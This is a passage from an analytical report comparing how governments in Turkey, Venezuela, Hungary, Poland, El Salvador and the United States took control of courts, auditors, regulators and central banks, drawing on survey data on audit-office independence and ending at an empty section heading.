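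The 2017 constitutional amendments made that control permanent. They cut the council to 13 members. The president chooses four, parliament chooses seven, and the justice minister and a deputy hold the other two seats. Before the vote, the Venice Commission warned of a "personal regime" in *Proposed constitutional amendments “dangerous step backwards” for democracy* (2017). Seven years later, the Commission concluded that the appointment rules gave the executive "complete control" of the council, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top judicial board is under ‘complete’ executive control*.

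*Judicial Self-Government as Experimental Constitutional Politics* counts sharp turns in the design of Turkey's judicial council in 1971, 1982, 2010, 2014 and 2017. Turkish governments were remaking the council long before the AKP existed, so some of what looks like one party's project over fifteen years may continue an older habit.

#### The Court of Accounts

A law passed in December 2010 let Turkey's supreme audit institution, the Court of Accounts, examine how well public bodies spent money, not just whether they spent it legally. SIGMA's *Assessment Turkey* (2011), from a joint program of the OECD and the European Union, described the law as a promising step forward. Less than two years later, in July 2012, parliament limited these audits and set up a mediation procedure for disputes between auditors and the bodies they audit.

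The auditors had nearly finished their work by then. According to SIGMA's *Assessment Turkey* (2013), they carried out 504 audits in 2012, covering 97 percent of budgeted spending. Parliament received the audits of state enterprises, but the Court of Accounts decided that the new law prevented it from adopting the other reports, so it never submitted them. Three of the five general reports required each year were also missing. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Court of Accounts won’t audit public spending for another three years* put the number of withheld audit reports at 132.

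The government got this result without replacing the auditors, so a dataset that recorded only dismissals and appointments would have missed the episode. According to SIGMA, the office kept its own budget, its access to records and a president elected by parliament, and in principle it met international standards of independence. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of the 2012 law, but the annulment was not yet binding in April 2013 because the official gazette had not published it.

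A later amendment allowed public institutions to delay submitting the accounts that auditors needed for up to three years. The finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, said the institutions could not yet produce detailed financial statements and that the two sides had failed to convince each other, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Public institutions unable to provide financial statements*. The opposition saw the delay as an attempt to keep the accounts from parliament. Reporting had partly resumed by the end of 2015, when the office sent parliament its detailed audits of 74 state companies but published only a 236-page summary, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Court of Accounts doesn’t reveal audit reports, raising concerns about transparency*.

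#### Regulators and the central bank

The August 2011 decree was about organizing a new ministry for European Union affairs, but one clause let ministers supervise all the activities of independent regulators. Euromoney's *Political risks rise in Turkey* reported that this affected ten bodies, including the banking, capital markets and energy regulators. In a commentary that September, the Ankara research foundation TEPAV objected that the supervision was political, since courts and the Court of Accounts already reviewed these bodies.

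It is debatable whether the August 2011 change counts as a capture, because it let ministers inspect regulators' decisions but not overturn them. A regulator might still have given way to avoid an inspection. Stronger control came with the presidential system. *Analysis of Institutional Independence and Autonomy* finds that centralized appointments and budgets have since weakened the regulators' autonomy considerably.

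The central bank had been legally independent since 2001. Erdoğan, who opposed high interest rates, removed its governor in July 2019, another in November 2020 and a third in March 2021, two days after a large rate increase. The first dismissal came almost eight years after the decree on regulators, and Erdoğan did not need the decree for any of the three.

#### The election board

The captures of the judicial council and the election board are more closely connected. The judicial council picks most of the judges on the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court of appeal, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court. Those two courts elect the election board's 11 members from among their own judges. A government that controls the council can therefore reshape the board over time without changing the election law.

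Two decisions raised doubts about Turkey's election board. During the 2017 referendum it accepted ballots without the official stamp while voting was under way, and the new constitution passed with 51.4 percent. In May 2019 it voted seven to four to annul Ekrem İmamoğlu's narrow win in Istanbul's mayoral election, on the ground that some polling officials were not civil servants. But İmamoğlu won the repeat election by about 800,000 votes, and the board confirmed the result. These decisions suggest that the board would help the government in a close contest but would not reverse a clear defeat, though neither establishes a date of capture.

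#### The Atalay case

In April 2022 a court sentenced the lawyer Can Atalay to 18 years in prison over the Gezi Park protests of 2013. He won a seat in parliament in May 2023 while in prison. On October 25, 2023, the Constitutional Court ruled in favor of his release, but the Court of Cassation refused to comply and asked prosecutors to investigate the judges who had ruled for him. Global Voices' *A silent ‘coup’ in Turkey deepens political and judicial crisis* (2023) described this as the first clash between the country's two top courts. Lower courts had already defied the Constitutional Court in 2018, when it ruled for two jailed journalists.

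The Constitutional Court ruled again on December 21, finding that the failure to enforce its first ruling had itself violated Atalay's rights, according to its *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding a Violation* (2023). On January 3, 2024, the Court of Cassation replied that the second ruling had no legal value. It also claimed the authority to decide whether to comply with such rulings, as Duvar English's *Top Turkish appeals court ignores Constitutional Court ruling* reported. Parliament removed Atalay from his seat later that month. Erdoğan had sided with the Court of Cassation and accused the constitutional judges of "a series of mistakes", according to Medya News.

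By then, presidents from the AKP or parliaments in which it was the largest party had chosen all 15 constitutional judges. A majority of them still ruled for Atalay, so control over appointments does not settle every case. The government did not need it to, because another court was willing to ignore the ruling. V-Dem's compliance rating may capture this kind of bypass poorly, since it measures whether the government obeys the court, and here the government could say that it was respecting a dispute between judges.

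Other courts have done the same. *The Effectiveness of the Turkish Constitutional Court* (2025) describes a pattern of defiance that officials tolerate, citing the cases of Atalay and Tayfun Kahraman, for whom the Constitutional Court had ordered new proceedings. On November 17, 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ordered Atalay's immediate release and told Turkey to ensure that its courts follow Constitutional Court rulings (Bianet's *ECtHR*, 2026). It found four violations and awarded €32,500, but the judgment is not yet final (EconoTimes' *European Court Orders Türkiye to Release Lawmaker Can Atalay*, 2026). A week later Atalay was still asking the speaker of parliament to restore his seat (Bianet's *Herkesi sorumluluğa çağırırken kendi sorumluluğunuzu yerine getirin*, 2026).

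### Venezuela from 1999 to 2026

Venezuela's takeover moved much faster at first than Turkey's. Hugo Chávez became president in February 1999 without a majority in Congress, so he asked voters to approve a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. His supporters won more than 120 of its 131 seats in July. In August the assembly declared a judicial emergency and set up a commission that suspended or removed hundreds of judges. The Supreme Court accepted the assembly's authority. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, said the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered, and she resigned in protest.

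Voters approved the constitution on December 15. A week later the assembly issued a single decree that dissolved Congress, replaced the Supreme Court with a Supreme Tribunal, and named the Tribunal's judges, a prosecutor general, a comptroller general (the head of the national audit office), an ombudsman and an electoral council. Some of these appointments were provisional. In December 2000 the new National Assembly made longer-term ones, skipping the nominating committees that the constitution required. It chose Chávez's vice president, Isaías Rodríguez, as prosecutor general.

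#### The Tribunal that ruled against Chávez

Chávez did not fully control the Supreme Tribunal in 2002, although appointments alone would suggest that every institution had fallen by the end of 2000. On August 14, 2002, four months after a coup that had removed him for two days, the Tribunal voted 11 to 8 not to try four officers accused of taking part. Several of its judges were close to Luis Miquilena, who had helped Chávez win power and then broken with him. Like the Turkish judicial council of 2010, the Tribunal had been captured by a coalition, and it became harder to control when the coalition split.

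The government responded through the National Assembly, which in May 2004 voted by simple majority to enlarge the Tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and to give itself an easier way to remove judges. The Assembly soon annulled the appointment of the judge who had written the 2002 decision, and in December it filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies. The enlarged Tribunal set the 2002 decision aside the following year. Capturing the court therefore took five years from the constituent assembly's decree, even though that assembly had appointed all of the Tribunal's original judges.

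#### The electoral council and the central bank

The electoral council went through a similar cycle. A more balanced council replaced the provisional one in 2000. In late 2002 it accepted an opposition petition for a referendum on whether Chávez should resign, but the Tribunal stopped the referendum. In August 2003 the National Assembly could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to appoint a new council, so the Tribunal's constitutional chamber appointed one. Three of its five members were generally seen as favorable to the government. Some observers date the council's capture to 2006, because the assembly that year appointed a council with only one member close to the opposition.

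Even so, the council announced Chávez's narrow defeat in the 2007 constitutional referendum and the opposition's landslide in the 2015 legislative election. Results by polling station were available both times, so a false total would have been easy to expose. In 2024 the council withheld the polling-station results.

The capture of the central bank has no clear date, because the government bypassed the bank a decade before it secured sole control of the board. In July 2005 a law obliged the bank to hand part of its reserves to a government fund, which took away much of its control over money without replacing its directors. On December 30, 2015, days before the opposition took over the National Assembly, President Nicolás Maduro issued a decree removing the assembly's role in choosing the directors.

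#### Luisa Ortega's break with the government

Luisa Ortega Díaz became prosecutor general in December 2007, and her office prosecuted prominent opponents of the government. In late March 2017 the Supreme Tribunal took over the powers of the opposition-controlled National Assembly. On March 31 Ortega declared on live television that the Tribunal had broken the constitutional order. The Tribunal withdrew part of its rulings the next day. She then challenged Maduro's plan for a second constituent assembly, but the Tribunal rejected her case. The new assembly dismissed her on August 5, in one of its first acts, and replaced her with the ombudsman, Tarek William Saab. She fled to Colombia soon afterward.

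Ortega's break resembles that of Marian Banaś, the Polish audit chief who turned against the party that had appointed him. In both cases, one person made an office independent that the government had good reason to consider safe. But Banaś kept his post for almost six years because Law and Justice could not easily dismiss him, whereas Ortega lost hers in about four months. Her fixed term did not protect her because the constituent assembly claimed power over every other institution.

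#### The 2024 election and the renewal of the Tribunal

The electoral council declared Maduro the winner of the July 28, 2024, presidential election without publishing results by polling station. The opposition published copies of tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. The government asked the Supreme Tribunal to settle the dispute, and in August its electoral chamber upheld the council's declaration, so the court did not serve as a check on the council.

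In January 2026 the United States captured Maduro. Tania D'Amelio, a Tribunal judge who had previously sat on the electoral council, read out the ruling ordering Vice President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president, according to La Verdad's *Más del 80 % de actuales magistrados chavistas del TSJ se postula* (2026). The oversight bodies changed little at first. Larry Devoe became prosecutor general, and critics saw his appointment as more continuity than change, according to Calderon's *Larry Devoe* (2026).

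The interim government and part of the opposition made completely renewing the Tribunal one of their first agreements (La Verdad's *La AN extiende hasta el 18 de noviembre el plazo*, 2026). The talks had US backing, and parliament enlarged the committee that selects candidates, according to La República's *Parlamento venezolano amplia comité para escoger magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026). But in August Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) reported that the Tribunal was bringing in substitute judges in violation of the order of succession set by law.

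More than 1,000 people applied for the new posts, including at least 16 of the Tribunal's 20 current judges (down from 32 before a 2022 law). The constitution limits judges to a single 12-year term, which gives opponents an obvious ground for objection. *Publican lista de candidatos a altos cargos del TSJ* (Eljuri, 2026) gave December 5 as the last day for objections, and the National Assembly is due to make the appointments on December 11. Conciencia es Dignidad argues that replacing the judges will mark a real break only if the selection has clear rules and public scrutiny (Barráez, 2026, *La renovación del Tribunal Supremo de Justicia es la primera gran prueba*). Maduro's party still leads the assembly, which makes the final choice, so the opposition's influence depends on whether the agreement holds.

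### Six countries compared

The table uses one rule to date captures in every country. A body counts as captured on the first day that a failed protection let the government's own choices hold its top post or most of its seats, or let a minister take command of it. A protection could fail through a new law, added seats, an early dismissal, or a two-thirds requirement that one party could meet alone. Routine appointments do not count, since every elected government fills some vacancies, and neither does bypassing a body. A body also still counts as independent if its new leaders soon act against the government, as Banaś and the Venezuelan Tribunal of 2002 did.

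An asterisk marks a disputed date or degree of independence. Time in the last three columns runs from the first capture, and the surviving bodies listed there are examples, not a full list.

| Country | First capture | Last capture | Months between | Power used | Independent after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | July 2010 (audit office) | September 2013 (ombudsman)* | 38 | Two-thirds majority | Constitutional Court, central bank, ombudsman | Ombudsman | None clearly |
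| El Salvador | May 2021 (constitutional judges, attorney general) | Mid-2024 (election tribunal)* | About 38 | Two-thirds majority | Election tribunal* | Election tribunal* | None clearly |
| Poland | March 2016 (prosecution service) | May 2020 (Supreme Court)* | 50 | Simple majority, allied president | Supreme Court, audit office, ombudsman | Supreme Court, audit office, ombudsman | Audit office, ombudsman |
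| Turkey | October 2014 (judicial council)* | July 2019 (central bank) | 57 | Simple majority, emergency, referendum | Constitutional Court, central bank | Constitutional Court*, central bank | Constitutional Court* |
| Venezuela | December 1999 (prosecutor, comptroller, ombudsman)* | December 2004 (Supreme Tribunal)* | 60 | Constituent assembly, then simple majority | Supreme Tribunal*, central bank | Supreme Tribunal*, central bank | Central bank* |
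| United States | January 2025 (inspectors general) | Still open | Unknown | Presidential dismissals | Federal courts, Congress's audit office | Not reached | Not reached |

The disputed dates make a large difference to the number of months.

| Country | Alternative choice | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | End with the Constitutional Court in spring 2013 | 33 |
| El Salvador | Count only the judges and the attorney general | 0 |
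| Poland | End with the judicial council in March 2018 | 24 |
| Turkey | Start with the council election of October 2010 | 105 |
| Venezuela | Start with the appointments of December 2000 | 48 |
| Venezuela | End with the central bank decree of December 2015 | 192 |

#### Whether special powers speed up the captures

On the main dates, the two governments with a two-thirds majority finished fastest, in a little over three years, while the others took between four and five. That fits the expectation that a constitutional majority speeds up the captures. But the ranking depends on which capture counts as Poland's last. If it was the judicial council, Law and Justice finished in 24 months with a simple majority, faster than Fidesz with two-thirds of the seats.

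There is better evidence that special powers produce sudden bursts of capture. Venezuela's constituent assembly installed the heads of several bodies by one decree, and El Salvador's legislature removed the constitutional judges and the attorney general in one sitting. Turkey's judicial council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors in a day. Poland had no comparable day because its government had to go after each body separately.

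A burst did not always bring every institution under the government's control. Venezuela had the most sweeping power of the six, but its Supreme Tribunal still ruled against the government almost three years later. Until 2024, El Salvador's election tribunal kept the members an earlier legislature had chosen. They were a limited check, though, because the tribunal registered President Nayib Bukele as a candidate for a second consecutive term after the new constitutional judges ruled that he could run.

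In all six countries, at least one body was still independent a year after the first capture, and in the five with long enough records, at least one was still independent after three years. Only some of these bodies could do much with their independence. For someone who wants an honest answer from at least one source, how long the last bodies stay independent matters more than how quickly the first ones are captured.

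#### What six chosen cases cannot show

Chávez sought a constituent assembly because he wanted to remake the state quickly, so his ambition could explain both the assembly and the speed of the captures. Erdoğan's government did not plan the 2016 coup attempt, so the emergency that followed is a somewhat better test of causation, but the government had already captured the judicial council by then.

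All six countries are well known because their governments attacked oversight bodies, so they are no guide to how often a government with the same powers leaves those bodies alone. In South Africa, for example, the African National Congress won more than two-thirds of the seats in 2004, and the Constitutional Court remained independent. A table of all governments that held such majorities, whether or not they attacked oversight bodies, would give a much better estimate of the risk.

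Time in office also distorts the comparison. A government may have captured few institutions because it was restrained, or because it lost power before it could capture more. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, so nobody knows whether it would eventually have captured the ombudsman and the audit office, while the AKP stayed in power.

The gap between the first and last capture also depends on how many bodies are counted. If bodies fell at random over fifteen years, the average gap would be five years for two bodies and just over 11 for seven. A country's takeover can therefore seem slower simply because researchers recorded more institutions. The Salvadoran figure of zero months covers only constitutional judges and an attorney general, while the longer spans elsewhere include auditors, ombudsmen or central banks.

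## Whether auditors and regulators fall before courts

In Hungary, Venezuela and the United States, an audit body was among the first oversight bodies to fall. In Poland, the government controlled the Constitutional Tribunal by the end of 2016 but never controlled the audit office. There are good arguments for expecting either result.

### Two predictions about auditors

An audit office usually has a single head, so a government can take it over by replacing one person, whereas it would need to replace eight judges to control a court of fifteen. Few voters could name their auditor general, so a dismissal is unlikely to set off large protests. The office also cannot strike down the law that removes its head. These weaknesses make an auditor easier to capture than a court, which suggests that auditors should fall first.

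The same weaknesses also make an auditor less worth capturing. A government that can ignore audit reports gains little from choosing who writes them, and may focus on judges and prosecutors instead.

The disagreement depends on how much more a government gains by capturing the audit office than by ignoring its reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of the office is worth 3 to the government and that the resulting criticism and legal trouble would take away 1. Capture looks worthwhile, with a net gain of 2. But if the government can also gain 2 by ignoring the reports, without that trouble, it has no reason to prefer capture. Auditors should therefore survive where their reports are easy to ignore, and fall early where a report can start a prosecution or swing an election.

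Regulators are more tempting targets because a government can use them against others. A loyal media regulator can refuse a license to a hostile station, and a loyal central bank can cut interest rates before an election.

The histories of five countries give the first prediction some support.

| Country | Audit body | Top court | Which fell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Captured in July 2010 | Captured by spring 2013 | Audit body |
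| Poland | Not captured | Captured by the end of 2016 | Court |
| Turkey | Bypassed in July 2012 | Partly independent, but other courts defy it | Audit body |
| Venezuela | Captured in December 1999 (disputed) | Captured in December 2004 (disputed) | Audit body |
| United States | Inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 | Not captured | Audit body |

The audit body fell before the courts in four of the five cases, which fits V-Dem's ordering, where executive oversight comes early. But some of the gap exists because courts take longer to capture. In Hungary, Fidesz began trying to control both institutions in 2010. It needed only one parliamentary vote to install a new audit chief, while seats on the Constitutional Court opened over several years. Poland's audit office stayed independent largely because its head, Marian Banaś, quarrelled with the party that had appointed him.

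### Audit offices around the world

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports public auditors, surveys the world's supreme audit institutions every three years. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) summarizes the 2023 survey, which covered 166 institutions. These are probably still the latest figures, since IDI planned to start its next survey in 2026 (*Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026*, 2025).

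Audit offices scored an average of 73 out of 100 for independence in 2023. Among offices that also took part in 2020, the average had dropped by one point, the third decline in a row, and the score for financial and administrative autonomy had dropped by four. In the World Bank's 2021 ratings of 118 countries, only 22 fully met the criteria for letting auditors control their own staffing, and in most countries the office's budget needed the approval of the government's budget authorities.

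#### Control without a new appointment

Several of the survey's questions concern pressure that a government can apply while leaving the auditor general in place.

| Pressure | Finding in 2023 | Earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% of offices reported interference in their budget process, including cuts and late payments | Not given |
| Access | Fewer than half had full access to the information they needed | 70% in 2017 |
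| Choice of audits | 15% reported severe interference | 15% in 2020 |
| Publication | Offices published 69% of their reports on average | 77% in 2020 |

Budget cuts can frighten auditors into caution. According to OECD/IDI, 74 percent of audit offices had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which they also audit. Denying auditors access to records leaves them without the evidence to support their conclusions. Withholding finished reports, as happened at Turkey's Court of Accounts in 2012, keeps that evidence from parliament and the public.

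In the same survey, 10 percent of audit chiefs reported undue interference in their work between 2021 and 2023. This figure could be too low, because auditors loyal to the government have no reason to complain. Offices that want more money may also exaggerate their budget troubles. The survey covers stable democracies and long-standing dictatorships as well as countries where democracy is declining, and it has no matching questions about judges. It therefore shows that auditors are losing independence, but not whether they lose it before courts do.

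Courts can protect auditors only if the law lets auditors go to court. Only 43 percent of the audit offices could appeal against interference to a supreme court or its equivalent, up from 39 percent in 2020. In the other countries, courts might stay independent for years and still be unable to protect auditors.

#### Cases of threatened independence

IDI also investigates individual threats to audit offices. It opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025 and issued four reports and seven statements of concern. Nine cases were in Europe, five in Africa, and four in Latin America and the Caribbean. These totals do not reliably show where auditors are in most danger, because an office whose head is loyal to the government is unlikely to ask for help.

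A government can stop an auditor from working before removing them from office, as happened in Ghana and Sierra Leone. In July 2020 Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, ordered Auditor-General Daniel Domelevo to take months of accumulated leave. When Domelevo returned in March 2021, officials promptly told him that he had passed retirement age. The Supreme Court ruled the leave order unconstitutional in May 2023, more than two years after he had left. In Sierra Leone, the president suspended Auditor-General Lara Taylor-Pearce in November 2021, shortly before her office was due to publish its annual report. Three years later, Parliament voted to remove her.

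Ghana's court outlasted its auditor and ruled for him, but too late to return him to office.

### Regulators

Giving an agency legal independence can lead to more political appointments. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 top appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed to agencies with more formal independence, probably because ministers who cannot give an agency orders care more about who runs it. The countries were mostly healthy democracies, so a party tie alone is weak evidence that an agency has been captured.

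#### Central banks

Economists have measured the independence of central banks for longer than that of any other regulator. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries. They scored each country's central bank laws, but because governments often ignored those laws, they also counted how often the bank's governor changed. Between 1950 and 1989, turnover ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina. They suggested that a bank probably loses independence above 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, because governors who rarely outlast an election cycle have reason to please the government.

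By this measure, Turkey's central bank clearly lost its independence. It changed governors five times in the six years from 2019 to 2024, a rate of 0.83 a year, although one of the five resigned. But the measure can fail, because a governor can also last when the government is satisfied with him, as happened in Hungary. In 2010 Orbán's government cut the pay of the governor, András Simor, by about three-quarters, but he stayed until his term ended in March 2013. Orbán then chose his own economy minister, György Matolcsy, who served for 12 years. Counting Matolcsy's departure gives a rate of only 0.08.

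Turnover also doesn't measure pressure on governors who stay. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder studied country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onward. In an average year, about 10 percent of the banks reportedly faced political pressure, including many with strong legal protection. Most of the pressure was for easier monetary policy, such as lower interest rates. In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023), Michael Gavin and Mark Manger found that populist governments put more pressure on central banks than other governments do, though financial markets can restrain them.

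Markets help explain why some central banks outlast auditors. Investors may sell a country's currency within hours of a central bank governor's dismissal, but dismissing an auditor rarely moves prices. In Turkey, Erdoğan first dismissed a governor seven years after his party restricted the Court of Accounts. Market pressure did not prevent the dismissals, however, and the lira fell sharply after the third.

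#### Media, competition and data protection authorities

No comparable count exists for media, competition and data protection authorities, so the evidence comes from individual countries. In Hungary, Fidesz filled all five seats on the new Media Council in 2010, well before the party controlled the Constitutional Court. Ten years later the council refused to renew the license of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, which went off the air in February 2021.

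Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, lost his post at the end of 2011, when the government abolished his office and opened a new authority under a different head. His six-year term had been due to run until September 2014. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that ending his term early had violated EU law, but Jóri did not get the job back.

The government bypassed the competition authority. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets gave them to a single foundation. A merger of that size would normally need the authority's approval, but the government declared it to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review no matter who led the authority.

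Two of these three regulators lost their independence before the Constitutional Court did. But Hungary's government had a two-thirds majority, and a weaker government might have had to leave the regulators alone or wait for terms to end.

### The United States from January 2025 to December 2026

The United States is a different test because its courts remained independent while the president removed officials from other oversight bodies. It also shows that an independent court can make those bodies less independent.

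#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside. On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump began dismissing them. Nord and colleagues count dismissals at 17 or more agencies. The president may remove an inspector general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. The White House argued that a new president is entitled to choose his own people. In 1981, before the notice requirement existed, Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later rehired some of them.

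Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could then give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The court's independence therefore did little to protect the auditors.

The White House continued to put pressure on the remaining inspectors through their funding. In October 2025 its budget office withheld money from the council that supports them, and several websites that published their reports went offline. The office later released some of the money.

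#### The independent commissions

Congress put many federal regulators under commissions with members from both parties, whom the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed dozens of these officials without giving such a reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued.

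An executive order of February 2025 also required the commissions to submit major rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's reading of the law. The order applied even to commissioners who kept their seats, but made an exception for monetary policy. The same month, Trump removed a Democratic commissioner from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. By May, other departures had left the commission without the quorum it needed to act, which shows that empty seats can disable a regulator even if nobody takes it over.

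The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, shows what a cooperative regulator can do. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened action over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week. That December, Carr told senators that the commission was not independent, and the commission stopped describing itself as independent on its website.

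#### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He said that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision protecting FTC commissioners from this kind of dismissal.

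The Supreme Court let Slaughter's dismissal from the FTC stand while the case continued. Justice Elena Kagan objected that this could extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Slaughter was out of office for months before the Court changed the rule that had protected her.

The U.S. Supreme Court issued its final decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on June 29, 2026. By six votes to three, it struck down the commissioners' protection and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The decision formally concerned only the FTC, but the majority defined executive power to include writing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing private parties for the government. Most commissions do at least one of these. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissent listed the regulators of nuclear power,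 energy and consumer products among the exposed agencies, along with the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants.

#### The argument for presidential control

The administration argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one elected president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Voters can't dismiss a commissioner with a seven-year term who makes rules they dislike, but if the president can, they know whom to blame. The majority quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest official to the president, and from the president to the community. In the commentary *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) supports the ruling and stresses that it gives the same power to any president.

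Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. *A President Unbound*, a critical legal commentary, argues that the Court adopted the unitary executive theory, under which the president alone holds all executive power. Trump welcomed the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

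The democratic argument for presidential control is strongest for regulators that make policy, such as the FTC. A voter who wants different competition rules can fairly expect to get them by electing a different president. The argument is weaker for officials who investigate the president's administration, because voters can punish wrongdoing only if they learn about it. Inspectors general make no rules for private firms, so their independence takes little control over policy away from voters.

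Reversing the change would be hard. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could take powers back from the commissions, or require a quorum or a supermajority before they act. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, expected a president to veto any law reducing these new powers. Overriding the veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

#### The Federal Reserve

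On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in a case about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 he had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. She denied wrongdoing, and a district judge blocked the dismissal. In *Trump v. Cook* the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. The majority found that the government had probably acted unlawfully because it had not given Cook a chance to answer the allegations (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

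The Court had signaled the exception in May 2025, when it called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. The majority relied on the history of the early national banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a contradiction with *Slaughter* and asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?", according to Talking Points Memo. Concern about financial markets may also have influenced the decision, though the majority did not base the exception on it.

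The ruling protected Cook from a dismissal without a hearing, but not from dismissal altogether. Trump soon tried again.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| After the June ruling | The White House tells Cook that Trump is considering firing her |
| Early October | Trump sets up a committee to investigate her and schedules a White House hearing for November 5 |
| October 14 | Cook's lawyers call the committee biased |
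| November 6 | Both sides ask a judge to pause their lawsuit, with a White House hearing still ahead |

The four steps come, in order, from CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026), PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) and Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). One of Cook's lawyers also said Cook had "no legal obligation" to attend, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. If a committee chosen by the president can supply both the hearing and the cause, the protection may only delay removal by a few months. The courts have not yet decided how fair such a hearing must be, or whether the allegations against Cook would be sufficient cause.

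#### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the supreme audit institution of the United States. It is part of the legislative branch, and the president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general. Congress can, but only by impeachment or a joint resolution. In May 2025 GAO refused to admit a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting unit, saying that GAO was not part of the executive branch.

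During 2025, GAO found several times that the administration had illegally withheld money approved by Congress, including funds for libraries and electric vehicle chargers. White House budget director Russell Vought replied that GAO should not exist. OECD/IDI note that attacks on an auditor's credibility often come before attempts to weaken its independence. House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million, but the law Congress passed in November 2025 kept it at about $812 million.

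GAO's independence did not get the money released. A 1974 law lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sue when a president withholds funds. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration hold back $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because that law probably barred aid groups from bringing such a suit. That made the comptroller general's power to sue more important, but Gene Dodaro had not used it against the administration when his 15-year term ended in December 2025. His deputy, Orice Williams Brown, became acting head. The president nominates the permanent successor with advice from a congressional commission, and the Senate must confirm the choice, so the vacancy may give the president influence over GAO that he could not gain by dismissing its head.

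The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who heads GAO, partly because the office has little power. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the comptroller general could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove whoever holds the post. Under *Slaughter*, most bodies that do exercise executive power must answer to the president. Outside the Federal Reserve and the courts, American law now gives the strongest independence to bodies that can report on the government but cannot give it orders.

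#### Rulings for and against the administration

Nord and colleagues count more than 600 lawsuits against the administration by early 2026. A selection of major rulings shows judges were willing to decide against it.

| Date | Issue | Result for the administration |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | Orders punishing law firms that had represented Trump's opponents | Lost before four district judges, then appealed |
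| June 2025 | Orders by single judges blocking a policy nationwide | Won in the Supreme Court |
| September 2025 | Dismissal of inspectors general | Lost, but did not have to reinstate them |
| September 2025 | Withholding $4 billion in foreign aid | Won in the Supreme Court, for the time being |
| December 2025 | Deploying the National Guard around Chicago | Lost in the Supreme Court, for the time being |
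| February 2026 | Tariffs imposed under an emergency law | Lost in the Supreme Court |
| June 2026 | Dismissal of FTC commissioners | Won in the Supreme Court |
| June 2026 | Dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor | Lost in the Supreme Court, for the time being |

The selection leaves out hundreds of cases, so it cannot show how often the administration wins. Some losses did not change policy much. After the tariff ruling, Trump imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. According to Nord and colleagues, the administration has also refused to follow some court orders, and its allies have sought to impeach judges who ruled against it.

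#### What the ratings show

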